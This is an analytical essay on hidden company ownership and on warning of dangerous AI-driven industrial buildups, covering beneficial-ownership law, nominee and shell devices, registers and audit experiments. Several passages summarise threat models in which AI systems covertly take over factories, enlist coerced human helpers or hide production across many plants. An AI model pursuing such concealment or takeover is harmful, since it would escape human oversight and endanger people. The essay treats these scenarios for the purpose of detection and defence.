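# Hidden ownership and the control of productive capacity when AI systems run firms

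## Why warning depends on knowing who directs factories, fleets and power plants

Hidden ownership means that the person or organisation on record as owning a firm or asset is not the one that decides what it does. Much of it is lawful. Investors keep their names off registers for privacy, for tax reasons or to withhold information from rivals. Smugglers and secret weapons programmes use the same methods. AI complicates this because software now makes some of the decisions inside firms and may in time make most of them.

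On 12 September 2026, for example, the Chinese company UBTECH started production at a humanoid robot plant in Liuzhou, in the Guangxi region. Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026) and Xinhua's *Humanoid robot mass-production plant put into operation in Liuzhou, China* (2026) both put its capacity at 10,000 robots a year and its pace at one robot every ten minutes. At that pace, 10,000 robots take about 1,670 hours, or some 208 eight-hour shifts. If the line holds its pace and the parts arrive, UBTECH could double its output by adding a second shift, without new construction.

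Suppose it does, and an outside observer wants to know what the extra 10,000 robots mean. Counting them is the easy part. Each robot carries its own serial number, according to 曹 (2026), in *Weltweit erste intelligente Fabrik für humanoide Roboter nimmt die Produktion auf*, and the finished machines have to leave by road or rail. The observer might even get a list of buyers: a leasing company, a warehouse operator, forty small firms registered in a dozen places. None of this settles whether the forty small firms are forty customers or one, or who decides where their robots go next. (The buyers are invented. Nothing suggests that UBTECH's real ones are anything but ordinary.)

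The same gap exists worldwide. The International Federation of Robotics, the robot makers' trade body, reports in *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* that 5 million industrial robots were at work in 2025, up 9% in a year. China installed 354,000 of that year's 600,000-odd new robots, and Chinese suppliers sold 55% of those. The federation breaks its figures down by country, industry and supplier, but not by who directs the robots.

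### Companies, capacity and warning

A company is a legal person. It can own land, sign contracts and go to court in its own name, and it continues to exist when the people in it leave. A share is a part of its ownership, usually with a vote and a claim on the profits. Shareholders elect directors, who run the company or hire managers to do so. Director is a formal office, and whoever actually directs the firm may hold no office in it.

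Under limited liability, shareholders can ordinarily lose only what they put in. This lets strangers pool money for a railway or a steelworks without risking their houses, but it also makes a company cheap to abandon. Because one company can own shares in another, ownership can pass through a chain of named companies in several countries. Many governments now require firms to report their beneficial owner, the person at the end of the chain. The rules vary by jurisdiction, and lawyers have not yet settled how they apply to a firm run by AI agents.

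Productive capacity is what plants, machines, vehicles and energy assets can make, move or power in a given time, including what they could do if their operators switched them to other uses. Those other uses matter because much of this capacity is dual-use, meaning it can serve both civilian and military ends. A line that assembles delivery drones can assemble armed ones after some retooling, and a power plant can supply civilian or military users.

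Warning is a judgement that a threat is forming, made early enough for someone to act on it. Intelligence analysts distinguish tactical warning, which concerns where and when an attack will come, from strategic warning, which concerns changes in a threat large enough to make a government rethink its readiness. *Warning Intelligence* (Grabo, 1987) draws on 30 years of strategic warning analysis for the US Department of Defense. An industrial buildup calls for strategic warning because it may come years before anyone uses the machines.

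### Why physical buildup should give defenders time

An AI system may plan in seconds, but planning alone has no physical effect. Holden Karnofsky's Cold Takes essay *AI could defeat all of us combined* addresses the objection that AIs without bodies cannot be dangerous. Karnofsky argues that hostile AIs would first need sites of their own where they could safely run servers and factories and build robots or drones, because humans could attack or switch off the few places that house most servers. The AIs would have to build, buy or take over these sites, and people might notice any of the three.

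Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at the research organisation RAND, was a sceptic when his team set out to show that no scenario makes AI conclusively an extinction threat. They could not quite do it. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* he writes that an AI would need to have extinction as its objective, control the key physical systems, get human help and hide its actions for long enough, and be able to carry on without people. One of his team's scenarios involves the industrial production of a few hundred megatons of certain potent greenhouse gases, which is less than the mass of plastic that people make each year but would make the planet uninhabitable. People would probably notice chemical output on that scale in total, but they might not notice that several hundred unremarkable plants were all filling orders for the same party.

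Construction times give a rough idea of how long defenders would have. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* gives a record of 122 days for building a large AI computing cluster, set by Colossus, and a more typical time of one to two years. Meta's planned Hyperion site has a lead time of four to five years. Even with Colossus, anyone with satellite pictures had four months to watch the construction.

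How long AI will go on needing people is in dispute. In Cotra and Lee, in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra of the evaluation group METR thinks it more likely than not that within ten years AI systems could maintain and expand their own physical base with no human labour at all. The journalist Timothy B. Lee puts the chance below 10% within twenty. He points to sidewalk delivery robots, which seemed to him on the verge of being everywhere six years earlier and still are not, and to robots that wear out an elbow motor in a week. Yet the two would watch much the same things: how many humanoid robots factories turn out, how good the hands are, what repairs cost. Cotra would also track how many people the AI supply chain still needs, since once the number falls to thousands or hundreds, a few coerced or willing helpers could be enough. These are nearly all measures of machines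 and labour. (Their question was self-sufficiency, for which such measures make sense.)

Construction would give much less warning, though, if an AI took over existing plants. *Wouldn't AI need to grow into a whole civilization*, from If Anyone Builds It, the online companion to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, points out that an AI could take control of industrial machines that people have already built and use existing robots to build better robot factories. A change of control would not by itself show up in satellite images or in a count of plants. Some harms also require no plant. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, gives the example of a bad actor using a superhuman AI programmer to hack the financial system or a virology lab. Watching factories or knowing who owns them would not help against such an attack.

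### The industrial explosion

All of this assumes that a large buildup would stand out. It might not, if AI makes the whole economy grow fast.

*The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), by Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, describes such an economy. They label it a rough research note and hold it with less confidence than their other work. Their scenario has three stages. In the first, AI directs human labour. Workers wear phones with cameras and microphones, and each receives their next instruction through software. Davidson and Hadshar guess that this could double the average worker's output, that better organisation could triple firms' output, and that office workers moving into manual jobs could double the total again. They put the combined gain at about tenfold.

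Next come factories that run without people. No single robot copies itself; rather, a whole array of machines makes the parts for more machines, and the array grows. Davidson and Hadshar estimate the doubling time in two ways:

- US manufacturing in 2022 produced value equal to about half its physical capital, so such capital could reproduce itself in roughly two years. Better management by AI might cut that by a factor of two to four.
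- A humanoid robot that worked around the clock, at twice the average worker's productivity, would earn about $240,000 a year. At a cost of $100,000 it would pay for itself in five months. New factories and the price of haste stretch this to one or two years, and cheap AI labour brings it back to about one.

The main text gives a doubling time on the order of a year, but the appendix ends on "a few years". The growth rate itself would also double after every one to five doublings, based on the paper's interpretation of past cost declines. The last stage is nanotechnology, machines at a very small scale, with doublings in days or weeks. The evidence for this stage is mostly biological: fruit flies can double their numbers in days and rats in about six weeks. This shows that it is physically possible for something to double that fast, but it deserves much less weight than the factory calculations.

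Davidson and Hadshar give several reasons why the speed matters, including that "many routes to AI takeover go via AI controlling new physical infrastructure", but they do not develop this point. They also worry that a country that leads in AI and robotics could gain a decisive military advantage. In the Forethought podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss whether an economy twice the size of its rival could end up 30 years ahead in technology.

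In the opening stage, the workers, buildings and machines stay the same. Only the source of the instructions changes, and it changes before any robot arrives, so warning depends on knowing who gives the instructions.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, gets a similar growth rate from better data. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), he uses US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others to compute the Von Neumann rate. His earlier, more technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion*, defines this as the fastest growth possible when an economy reinvests all its output. A fully automated economy using 2017 methods would double in about a year, or in well under two years with construction delays included. Growth would be slower at first because it would start from today's factories. Total output would take several years to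 double, and electricity output would take about four years to double once and two more to double again.

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti, economists at Stanford, expect nothing so quick. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, a paper they mark as preliminary, model output $Y$ as a combination of tasks $Y_i$:

$$Y = \Big(\sum_i Y_i^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\Big)^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}, \qquad \sigma < 1.$$

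The number $\sigma$ measures how easily one task can stand in for another. When $\sigma$ is below one, every task is essential. For example, if $\sigma = 1/2$ and two tasks each produce 2 units, total output is 1. If AI then makes one task infinitely productive, total output rises only to 2, because the other task is a "weak link" that limits it. When Jones and Tonetti fit the model to US history and run it forward, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. In their extreme case, where the whole economy improves as fast as the computer industry has, growth explodes, but not until around 2060.

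Some writers dispute the constraint. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) notes that growth in Jones's fastest scenario reaches 13% by 2040, and predicts at least 30% by then. Binder argues that workers freed from automated tasks can move to the others, so if humans must still do one task in twenty, production can grow twentyfold before it runs short of people. Lee's examples count against this, because a mine in Chile needs someone in Chile and can't use a laid-off office worker in Ohio.

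Part of the disagreement is about what to count. Jones and Tonetti model the output of the whole economy, including services. Binder counts physical goods, and so does *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which separates industrial expansion from GDP growth. GDP could therefore grow slowly while the number of factories, which is what matters for a military buildup, grows very fast. But nobody has settled whether the weak links lie inside manufacturing itself, for example in repair or mining. If they do, Jones and Tonetti's caution applies there too.

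For warning, the speed matters because it decides how much a defender can learn from seeing a plant grow. In odds form, Bayes' rule reads:

$$\frac{P(\text{threat}\mid\text{growth})}{P(\text{no threat}\mid\text{growth})} = \frac{P(\text{threat})}{P(\text{no threat})}\times\frac{P(\text{growth}\mid\text{threat})}{P(\text{growth}\mid\text{no threat})}.$$

Suppose every hostile operator would double its plants within a year. If only one innocent operator in a hundred does the same, seeing a doubling multiplies the odds that the operator is hostile by 100. If half of innocent operators do, it multiplies the odds by 2, and if all of them do, the observer learns nothing. Jones and Tonetti's slow baseline is close to the first case, and Binder's automated economy is close to the last. Electricity demand already shows a mild version of the effect. Knowledge at Wharton's *AI’s supply chain problem*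 discusses a US grid forecast in which AI data centres account for 94% of projected growth in load. A few years ago, a new site drawing as much power as a city would have called for an explanation, but now AI is the obvious one.

A fully autonomous sector that later dominates the economy could begin too small to stand out in the national accounts. In its section on the transition, *The AI Industrial Explosion* models a group of investors who divert a fraction of the economy's output into such a sector, which reinvests everything it makes and eventually dominates the rest. In this model, the size of the fraction does not affect the long-run growth rate. Investors who put in a tenth as much reach any given large size about 3.3 doublings later, or a little over three years at one doubling a year.

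### How much, who, and what for

Warning analysts traditionally ask about an adversary's capabilities and intentions. This works well when the adversary is known, as it was for an analyst counting tanks as they left a Soviet factory. For the forty small firms that bought robots in the opening example, analysts must also ask who directs them, which is a separate question from what that party could do or intends to do.

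Observers then have three separate questions to answer. Measurement establishes how much capacity exists, where it is and how fast it grows. Attribution establishes who directs a given firm or asset, whether that is a family, a ministry, a criminal group or an AI system. The third question is what that party intends. It is easy to mistake an answer to one of these for an answer to another. Fast growth looks sinister, so people read a purpose into it before they know who is directing it. A name on a share register looks like attribution, but it may belong to someone paid to sign. An observer who traces all forty buyers to one ministry still has to learn whether the ministry is preparing for floods or for war.

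The claim to test is that, in an economy growing fast through AI, knowing who directs productive capacity gives better warning of a dangerous buildup than measuring the capacity does. Measurement would still be useful if the claim were true, because a plant has to be found before anyone can ask who runs it. "Better" could mean earlier warning or fewer false alarms, and a method that does well on one might do badly on the other. The claim also depends on whether outsiders can find out who directs a firm in time to act.

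## How legal owners, beneficial owners and controllers differ

A company register should show the legal owner of each of the forty robot buyers, meaning the person or company named on the share register or title. The legal owner can usually sell the shares and vote them. But someone else may receive the profits, and a third person may decide where the robots go.

Anti-money-laundering law has exact terms for both, because banks must apply them to every company that wants an account. The fullest recent version is the European Union's Anti-Money Laundering Regulation (2024/1624), which lawmakers adopted in May 2024 and which applies from 10 July 2027. It defines a beneficial owner as a "natural person", meaning a human being, who ultimately owns or controls a company or trust. The search for a beneficial owner therefore cannot end at another company, and an AI system cannot be one, even if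 it makes the company's decisions.

### The ownership test and the control test

Owning and controlling are separate tests. Companies and banks must run both, even when the ownership test has already produced a name.

The ownership test has a threshold of 25% or more of the shares, the votes or some other ownership interest, such as a right to profits or to what is left when the company closes. For someone who holds shares through other companies, the rule is to multiply the percentages along each chain and then add up the chains. If $s_{c,k}$ is the holding at level $k$ of chain $c$, the person's interest is

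$$s=\sum_{c}\prod_{k}s_{c,k},$$

and the person is a beneficial owner if $s$ is at least 0.25. This is roughly the share of the firm's profits that would reach the person if every company in between paid out all it earned. It is a poor guide to who wins votes, because someone with a majority in a company decides how to cast all of that company's votes.

Control means being able to sway a firm strongly and "impose relevant decisions" on it, whether in person or through other companies. Someone who could intervene but never does is still a controller. Half the shares plus one give control through ownership, and in a chain this must hold at every level. Four powers always count as control by other means:

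- a majority of the votes, even if several people acting in concert share it
- the right to appoint or remove most of the board
- relevant veto or decision rights attached to a share
- the power to decide on paying out profits or moving assets.

Agreements between owners, family ties and nominee arrangements may also count, depending on the circumstances.

Article 54 covers chains that mix the two tests. Under it, a person is a beneficial owner if they control a company that holds 25% or more of the firm, or if they hold 25% or more of a company that controls the firm.

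The tests can produce a crowd. Euro Banking Association's *Managing the Transition into AMLR* (2026), a guide for bank staff, works through a firm in which a holding company owns 60% and one person owns the other 40% directly. Of the holding company's three shareholders, one has 65%, another has at least a quarter, and the last has a small stake with a veto over every major decision. All four people are beneficial owners of the firm. But only the 65% shareholder is in a position to give it orders. The veto holder can block them, and the other two can do neither without allies. An observer who wants to know who directs the firm has to ask why each name is on the list. (De facto control is wider still, since a contractor who runs the machines may have it without holding a share.)

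If the search finds no beneficial owner, the company must state that it has none, or that it could not determine one, and justify this. It must also give the details of all its senior managing officials, the people who run it from day to day. Listing these managers does not make them beneficial owners, and the company may not name them in place of a beneficial owner just because information is hard to get. Many statements that no owner was found are honest. The Euro Banking Association gives as reasons widely scattered shares, state ownership and legal forms that no individual controls.

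If a bank doubts what a company has declared about its owners, it must verify the identities of the company's managers, unless doing so would tip off the customer. It must also turn away customers it cannot check. The Euro Banking Association has asked regulators to clarify whether a bank that skips this step to avoid a tip-off has failed to check the customer.

### Three worked examples

If a person holds 60% of company A and 30% of company B, and each company holds 40% of a plant, the two chains give 24% and 12%. The person's total interest is 36%, above the 25% threshold. They would count as a beneficial owner even without B, because they control A and A holds more than a quarter of the plant, which is enough under Article 54. Addition matters when there is no majority at any level. With 40% of A and 40% of B, the person would control neither company but would still have 16% + 16% = 32%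 of the plant. The current German method, as Deloitte Legal describes it, counts a holding only if the owner has more than 50% at each level and does not allow percentages to be multiplied, so it would not count the 32%.

The calculation assumes that the plant's managers know who is behind A and B. It also leaves out the remaining 20% of the plant. If a cousin holds that 20% and votes it as the person asks, it combines with A's 40% to form a 60% majority. The register would then list the person as a 36% owner even though they control the plant.

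Suppose a person holds 51% of one company, which holds 51% of a second, which holds 51% of the plant. Multiplying the stakes gives the person an interest of $0.51^3$, or 13.3%, in the plant, far below the threshold. Yet the person can outvote everyone else in the top company, and so decides how it votes in the next one, and so on down to the plant. The control test covers this case because every link is a majority stake. With multiplication alone, the calculated interest would shrink as the chain grew longer. After ten such links it would be about 0.12%, but the person would still have the same control.

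The control test is easy to apply here because each majority is visible on paper. Suppose instead that the person holds 40% of a company that holds 40% of the plant, and that thousands of small investors who never vote hold the rest of both. The person's interest is 16% and neither holding is a majority, but the 40% holder wins every vote at each level. The person therefore still has control, which the regulation's preamble describes as the effective ability to impose one's will on a company's decisions. To detect this, a bank would need the voting figures from shareholders' meetings or an honest answer when it asks who controls the plant.

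In the last example, four nominees each hold 24% of the plant on behalf of one principal. Their combined stake is 96%, but none of them reaches the threshold, so their individual shareholdings don't identify a beneficial owner. In principle, the law still covers the principal through its provisions on nominees and on people acting in concert. Article 66 requires each nominee to tell the company who gave them their instructions, and requires the company to report this to the central register. Penalties can include fines for nominees who stay silent and a ban on the hidden owner voting or receiving profits. But only the nominees and the principal know of the arrangement, and they may have agreed to keep it secret.

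Lowering the threshold helps only somewhat, because a principal can divide the shares among more nominees. Under the earlier EU benchmark of "more than 25%", four nominees with exactly 25% each could have held a whole company. The new wording, "25% or more", raises the number to five. The European Commission may set a threshold of 15% or less for high-risk kinds of company, and by July 2030 it must report on whether to lower the general one. At 15%, the principal would need seven nominees to hold everything or four to hold a majority. At 5%, the numbers are 21 and 11. Each extra nominee costs money and might talk, but a well-funded principal can pay 11 people.

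The Euro Banking Association describes a similar case in which five relatives each own 20% of a company. Their family tie raises the possibility of joint control, so the company can report no beneficial owner only if there is evidence that they act independently. A bank would have no such reason to ask about joint control by four strangers who answered an advertisement.

### Devices that separate the name from the person

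Real schemes usually combine several devices. *Concealment of Beneficial Ownership* (2018) analyses 106 cases. It is a joint report by the Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which sets the international standards against money laundering, and the Egmont Group, a network of national financial intelligence units. Shell companies are a key feature of these cases and nominees appear in a large majority, while front companies and bearer shares are less common. The sample can only include schemes that came to the authorities' attention, so it leaves out any device that has always escaped detection.

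| Device | Fact it hides | Record that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Layered shell companies | Who is at the end of the chain | The share registers of every company in the chain |
| Nominee shareholder | Who decides the votes and receives the dividends | The nominee agreement; bank records of where the dividends go |
| Nominee director | Who makes the board's decisions | Powers of attorney; the list of people who can sign for the bank account |
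| Trust | Who may benefit, and who can direct the trustee | The trust deed and any side agreements |
| Shelf company | When the present owner took over | Dated filings of changes in directors and shareholders |
| Bearer shares | Who holds the shares today | Deposit records; attendance lists from shareholders' meetings |
| Circular ownership | That outside shareholders have no majority | The share registers of all the companies in the loop |

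A shell company has little or no business of its own, whereas a front company does real or apparent business and hides who or what it acts for. In a stack of shells, each share register shows only the next owner up, often in another country. The EU regulation requires the firm at the bottom to describe the whole structure, including the size of each holding. *Article 12 Understanding the ownership and control structure of the customer* (2026), a draft standard from the EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Authority (AMLA), sets the threshold for a "complex" structure at three or more layers between the firm and its beneficial owner. An investigator with access to every register could eventually trace the layers, but this may take too long to give timely warning.

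Nominees are harder to trace because their agreement with the person they act for is private. *Signatures for Sale* (Nielson and Sharman, 2022) points out that company law treats a nominee director like any other director, whatever they have promised someone else. It draws on an experiment in which researchers sent more than 20,000 emails asking for shell companies, bank accounts or both, and more than 7,000 providers responded. Of the providers willing to do business, 14% offered some kind of nominee without being asked. Providers often combine a nominee director with a power of attorney, which lets someone else act for the company. Some also market a "nominee beneficial owner", who poses as the person at the end of the ownership chain. The term contradicts itself, since a beneficial owner is by definition the real one, but the service would fool anyone who checks only that a name has been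 given.

Relatives and friends can also serve as nominal owners, without a contract. *Common Typologies of Abuse of Legal Persons and Arrangements*, guidance from the central bank of the United Arab Emirates (CBUAE), describes a Russian state agency that hired two companies to develop software, though neither had the expertise. The brother of the agency's research director controlled the nominal owners of one company and had transferred the other to complicit associates. Most of the money went into foreign shell companies, property and luxury goods. A share register would have shown only the associates' names. The payroll was more informative, because the first company's nominal owners drew a salary from it.

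Such traces may be common. The FATF and Egmont Group report that in many of the 106 cases, the hidden owner kept some direct control while also working through others. One of the warning signs they list is a company that has authorised numerous signatories without a business reason.

In a trust, a settlor hands assets to a trustee, who looks after them for the beneficiaries. The trustee is the legal owner and may look like an ordinary shareholder. If the trust holds a large enough stake in a firm, the regulation therefore counts the settlors, trustees, beneficiaries, protectors (people with powers over the trustee) and anyone else with ultimate control as beneficial owners of the firm. In a discretionary trust, the trustees choose later who will benefit, so the record must cover the pool of candidates and those who inherit by default.

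A shelf company is one that its founders registered and left dormant. Its buyer gets an old founding date, which makes the business look established. StAR, a joint initiative of the World Bank and the United Nations, reproduces a typical advertisement for "aged corporations". If the forty robot buyers had founding dates spread over fifteen years, they would look unrelated, even though they might all have changed hands in the same month.

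Bearer shares belong to whoever holds the paper certificate. Under the regulation, unlisted companies may no longer issue them and must convert existing ones, immobilise them or deposit them with a financial institution by 10 July 2029. After that date, any remaining bearer shares lose their votes and dividends, and a year later companies must cancel them. Tax Justice Network's *Strong on risks, loose on solutions* (2022) calls these shares one of the biggest risks to transparency, although they are not among the most common devices in the 106 cases. They could still be a major risk, because transferring them by hand leaves investigators little evidence.

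Circular ownership needs some arithmetic. Suppose that A owns 60% of B, B owns 60% of A, and an outside investor owns the other 40% of A. Each trip round the loop multiplies the investor's holding by $0.6\times0.6=0.36$, so the total interest in A is

$$0.4+0.4(0.36)+0.4(0.36)^2+\dots=\frac{0.4}{1-0.36}=62.5\%.$$

The investor owns most of A by this measure, but B outvotes the investor there 60 to 40. Because A holds the majority in B, the managers of the two companies can keep each other in office indefinitely. Many countries restrict such loops or suspend the voting rights involved. The regulation's ownership articles have no separate rule for these loops, so in practice someone has to notice that the managers are the controllers.

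### Lawful reasons for hiding an owner

Most of these devices have respectable uses. Nielson and Sharman quote a seller of nominee services who promises anonymity from the customer's "ex-spouse, boss, renters, mooching friends and family". People hiding from a violent former partner and families who fear kidnapping have stronger reasons to want it. Transparency International EU's *European Union's regulatory legislative framework on beneficial ownership* (2026) explains that in November 2022 the EU's Court of Justice struck down unrestricted public access to ownership registers because it violated the rights to private life and data protection.

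Tax is another lawful reason. A group that operates in ten countries may use an intermediate holding company so that governments do not tax the same profit twice. Investors who pool their money also need a vehicle to hold the plant, and if there are enough of them, nobody will own 25%. For investment funds, the regulation therefore also counts anyone who can define or influence the investment policy as a beneficial owner. Large investors appoint nominee directors openly. The European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, for example, uses them to oversee companies it has invested in.

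These uses limit what an observer can infer from hidden ownership. Nielson and Sharman think most nominee arrangements serve legal purposes. As an example with invented numbers, suppose one firm in a thousand belongs to a hostile buildup, 80% of hostile firms use nominees, and 10% of other firms do. An observer who flagged every firm with a nominee would flag about 125 innocent firms for each hostile one.

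It helps to ask whom the owner is hiding from. Privacy and safety are reasons to keep a name off a public website, but rarely to keep it from a bank or a regulator bound to secrecy. The seller's list of people to be anonymous from also includes the government. A tax treaty can explain why a holding company is in a particular country, but not why its director cannot say what the company does. A fund that really pools strangers' savings should easily be able to name the person who decides what it buys.

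## What ownership registers reveal and miss

A beneficial-ownership register is a government database in which companies name their beneficial owners. Without one, an investigator trying to identify a company's beneficial owners has to ask the company, its bank or the lawyer who set it up, and any of them might warn the owners.

Companies file the information themselves. According to Transparency International EU, the EU regulation requires a new company to report its beneficial owners without undue delay, report any change within 28 days and check its information at least once a year. A foreign company must also file if it becomes a customer of an EU bank, buys land, wins a public contract, or buys a very expensive car, boat or aircraft. It does not have to file when it buys robots or machine tools, but it would if it opened an EU bank account to pay for them.

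Registers are weakest at verification, because often only the company and its owner know who controls it. A registrar can confirm that a named person exists, but confirming that the person controls the company is much harder. The EU relies partly on banks, which must compare the register with what they know of a customer. If they conclude that an entry is wrong, they must invite the customer to correct it within 14 days. This comparison will catch careless mistakes, but not a lie told to both the bank and the register.

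A false entry can be a crime. In the United States, anyone who wilfully files a false report risks up to two years in prison. But a government can only punish people it can reach, and often that means the nominee. *Global Shell Games*, by Findley, Nielson and Sharman, describes a New Zealand shell company that hid the people behind an arms deal between North Korea and Iran. At the time, New Zealand law required a company to name only one director, who could be a nominee. A court convicted the director, Lu Zhang, on 74 counts. When the book came out in 2014, nobody had identified the people behind the deal.

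### The international standard

The Financial Action Task Force's main demand on company ownership, set out in its Recommendation 24, is that the authorities can obtain "adequate, accurate and timely information" on who owns and controls a company. The task force cannot make law, but nearly every country has committed to its standards, and small financial centres in particular fear its blacklist.

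Until 2022 a country could meet this demand by keeping a register, making companies hold the records, or relying on information that others, such as banks, already had. *Beneficial Ownership Transparency in the Financial Sector* (Ataoğuz, 2026) describes how the 2022 revision turned these alternatives into mandatory parts of one system. Banks must also identify their customers' owners themselves, whatever the register contains. Countries still choose the details, so their registers differ a good deal in who must file and who may see the records.

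*Anonymous shell companies* (Allred, Findley and colleagues, 2017) collected the grades that 160 countries had received on an earlier version of the rule. Only six were fully compliant, and 49 were not compliant at all. The task force's fifth round of evaluations will test whether countries comply better with the new version.

### The United States

Congress passed the Corporate Transparency Act in 2021 to create an ownership register for law enforcement, closed to the public. In March 2025 the Treasury Department stopped enforcing the act against American companies and then exempted them through an interim rule. The department made the exemption permanent in a final rule issued on 11 August 2026.

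*FinCEN Finalizes Narrowed Beneficial Ownership Reporting Regime* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise, explains what remains of the reporting requirement. (FinCEN is the Treasury bureau that runs the register.) Companies formed abroad that register to do business in a US state must still report within 30 days, but they need not name any American owners. Companies formed in the US are exempt, whatever their owners' nationality. A foreign buyer of robots who registers an existing foreign company in Delaware therefore has to report, but one who forms a new company there has nothing to file.

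The U.S. Treasury's *FinCEN Permanently Ends Beneficial Ownership Reporting Requirements* (2026) describes the reports as a burden on "millions of law-abiding business owners" and maintains that ending them does not compromise national security. On 27 October 2026 the attorneys general of 20 states and the District of Columbia sued. According to The Dispute Index's *21 states sue over Treasury rule ending U.S. company ownership reports* (2026), they say in their complaint that the rule exempts over 99.9% of the entities that originally had to report, and they call this a repeal of the act. Treasury responds that the act lets the Secretary exempt classes of entities. The court will have to decide whether that power extends to nearly all the entities the act covered.

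The states also object to FinCEN's plan to delete what Americans have already filed. FinCEN will identify these entries by details such as a US passport or driver's licence and, according to the complaint, intends to finish by February 2027. The states argue that the deletion would break federal record-keeping rules, and they have asked the court to halt it while the case proceeds. *State Attorneys General Sue to Challenge FinCEN’s Beneficial Ownership Reporting Rule*, by the law firm Sidley, notes that it is unclear whether the deletion has already begun.

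Deleting the ownership records could do more lasting harm to the register's usefulness for warning than exempting companies from filing. If the states win, or a later administration changes course, companies will have to file again, but they will report only who owns them at that time. An investigator who wants to know who controlled a firm in 2024, before it changed hands, will no longer have the record.

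Privacy is one argument for deleting ownership data that the government no longer requires, because the data can still leak. Some business owners object even to a closed register. In 2024 seven of them asked a federal court in Oregon to block the Corporate Transparency Act, arguing among other things that it compelled speech and amounted to an unlawful search. The court denied a preliminary injunction, as Wolters Kluwer's *Federal District Court in Oregon denies motion for preliminary injunction* (2024) reports. The Supreme Court declined to hear two other challenges on the first day of its 2026 term, according to MLex's *Corporate Transparency Act cases declined by US Supreme Court*. Its refusal to hear them leaves open whether the act is constitutional.

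Other records fill only part of the gap. New York has had its own law on limited liability companies since January 2026, but under state guidance only those formed outside the United States must report. Banks must still ask many companies who owns them when the companies open an account, but the federal government aims in March 2027 to propose changes to that rule too.

### The European Union

EU countries have had to keep ownership registers since a 2015 directive, which gave members of the public access only if they could show a "legitimate interest". A 2018 directive dropped this condition, but a Court of Justice ruling ended general public access in November 2022. A directive adopted in 2024 restores the legitimate interest condition.

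The court objected to letting anyone look up anyone else. Police, tax offices and financial intelligence units keep their access, so governments can still use the register for warning. The ruling matters more for outsiders. The 2024 directive treats journalists and civil society groups as having a legitimate interest if they work against money laundering, the crimes that produce the money, or terrorist financing. A journalist tracing a bribe easily qualifies. An arms control researcher who wants to know whether forty robot buyers have the same owner would have more difficulty, because buying many robots is not a crime and the researcher would have to connect the question to one.

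This drawback seems justified by the need to protect people who have good reason to hide from the public. But the directive could protect them equally well if it also recognised security research as a legitimate interest, because researchers would still have to apply and give a reason.

### The United Kingdom

Anyone can search the British register of "people with significant control" for free. For years Companies House, the agency that runs it, published what companies sent in without checking it. Findley, Gullo and colleagues (2022), in *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?*, found entries for a Mr Jesus Christ, whose country of residence was listed as "Heaven", and a Mr XXXXXX.

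The Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023 gave Companies House the power to question and reject filings. It also introduced identity checks, which became compulsory for new directors and new people with significant control on 18 November 2025, with a one-year transition for existing ones. These checks should remove obviously false names such as "Mr XXXXXX". They are much less effective against a paid nominee with a genuine passport, because Companies House still relies largely on companies to report who controls them.

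### What happened when researchers asked for anonymous companies

A register is only as accurate as the information it receives, and much of this comes through corporate service providers, the firms that set up companies for a fee. Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman tested these firms in 2010–11 in an experiment reported in *Global Shell Games*. They emailed providers, posing as consultants who wanted a company to limit their liability, cut their taxes and keep their affairs confidential. In each email, they asked what the company would cost and what identity documents the provider needed.

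Asking for confidentiality breaks no rule, so the test was how the provider replied. A provider that asked for a certified copy of a photo identity document counted as fully compliant, and one that accepted an uncertified copy counted as partly compliant. A provider that asked for no such document was offering a company that nobody could later trace to its owner. To avoid detection, the researchers varied the wording, used proxy servers to hide where the emails came from and waited at least three months before approaching a provider again.

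They made 7,146 approaches to almost 3,800 providers. Most approaches got no answer, but 22% of the providers that replied asked for no identification. The researchers also calculated how many providers a customer would have to approach, on average, to get one offer that required no identification. This number is $1/p$, where $p$ is the share of all approaches that succeed. It was about 11 worldwide, about 10 in the rich countries of the OECD, 12 in developing countries and more than 25 in tax havens.

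Despite their reputation for secrecy, tax havens were the hardest places to buy an untraceable company. Allred and colleagues found the same pattern in a related analysis of 2,280 emails. In OECD countries, 13.1% of emails produced an offer that required no photo identification, compared with 4.8% in havens. The United States stood out because only 660 of 2,996 approaches there got a reply, but 274 of those replies, or 42%, offered a company without asking about identity.

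The likely explanation is that havens were under more pressure. They earn part of their income from selling companies, and a blacklisting would hurt them badly. The United States helped write the rules and had less to fear from them. Findley and colleagues compared the results with a dataset of laws in 61 jurisdictions and found that places with stricter laws tended to have stricter providers, but the laws accounted for only about 17% of the variation. Allred and colleagues found that the task force's own grades on the company ownership rule explained less than 4% of the variation in what providers did.

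Reminding providers of the law did not help much either. In OECD countries, mentioning the international standard or the legal penalties for breaking it made no significant difference. In havens, mentioning penalties cut full compliance from 40% to 24%, while the share of unanswered emails rose from 35% to 45%. Some careful providers apparently decided not to deal with this customer at all.

The team repeated the experiment in 2020–21, with about 5,400 approaches for shell companies:

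| Result of the approach | 2010–11 | 2020–21 |
|---|---|---|
| No reply | 60.5% | 61.9% |
| Refusal | 10.5% | 14.5% |
| Certified photo identification required | 9.7% | 5.6% |
| Uncertified photo identification required | 10.2% | 9.1% |
| No identification required | 8.7% | 10.0% |

In the second round, a customer needed about 10 approaches instead of 11. Findley and colleagues warn against reading much into such a small change, because the second search found a different set of providers and some of the old ones had closed. But in the decade between the two rounds, governments had tightened their ownership rules and several had opened public registers. If those measures had made untraceable companies much harder to buy, customers should have needed more approaches in the second round.

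The researchers stopped before buying anything, so a provider might have asked for a passport later. But in an earlier study, Sharman followed 45 providers to the final step, and none changed its requirements. The sample also includes only firms that a web search can find, and more discreet firms may well be laxer. Both rounds of the experiment came before the latest EU and British rules.

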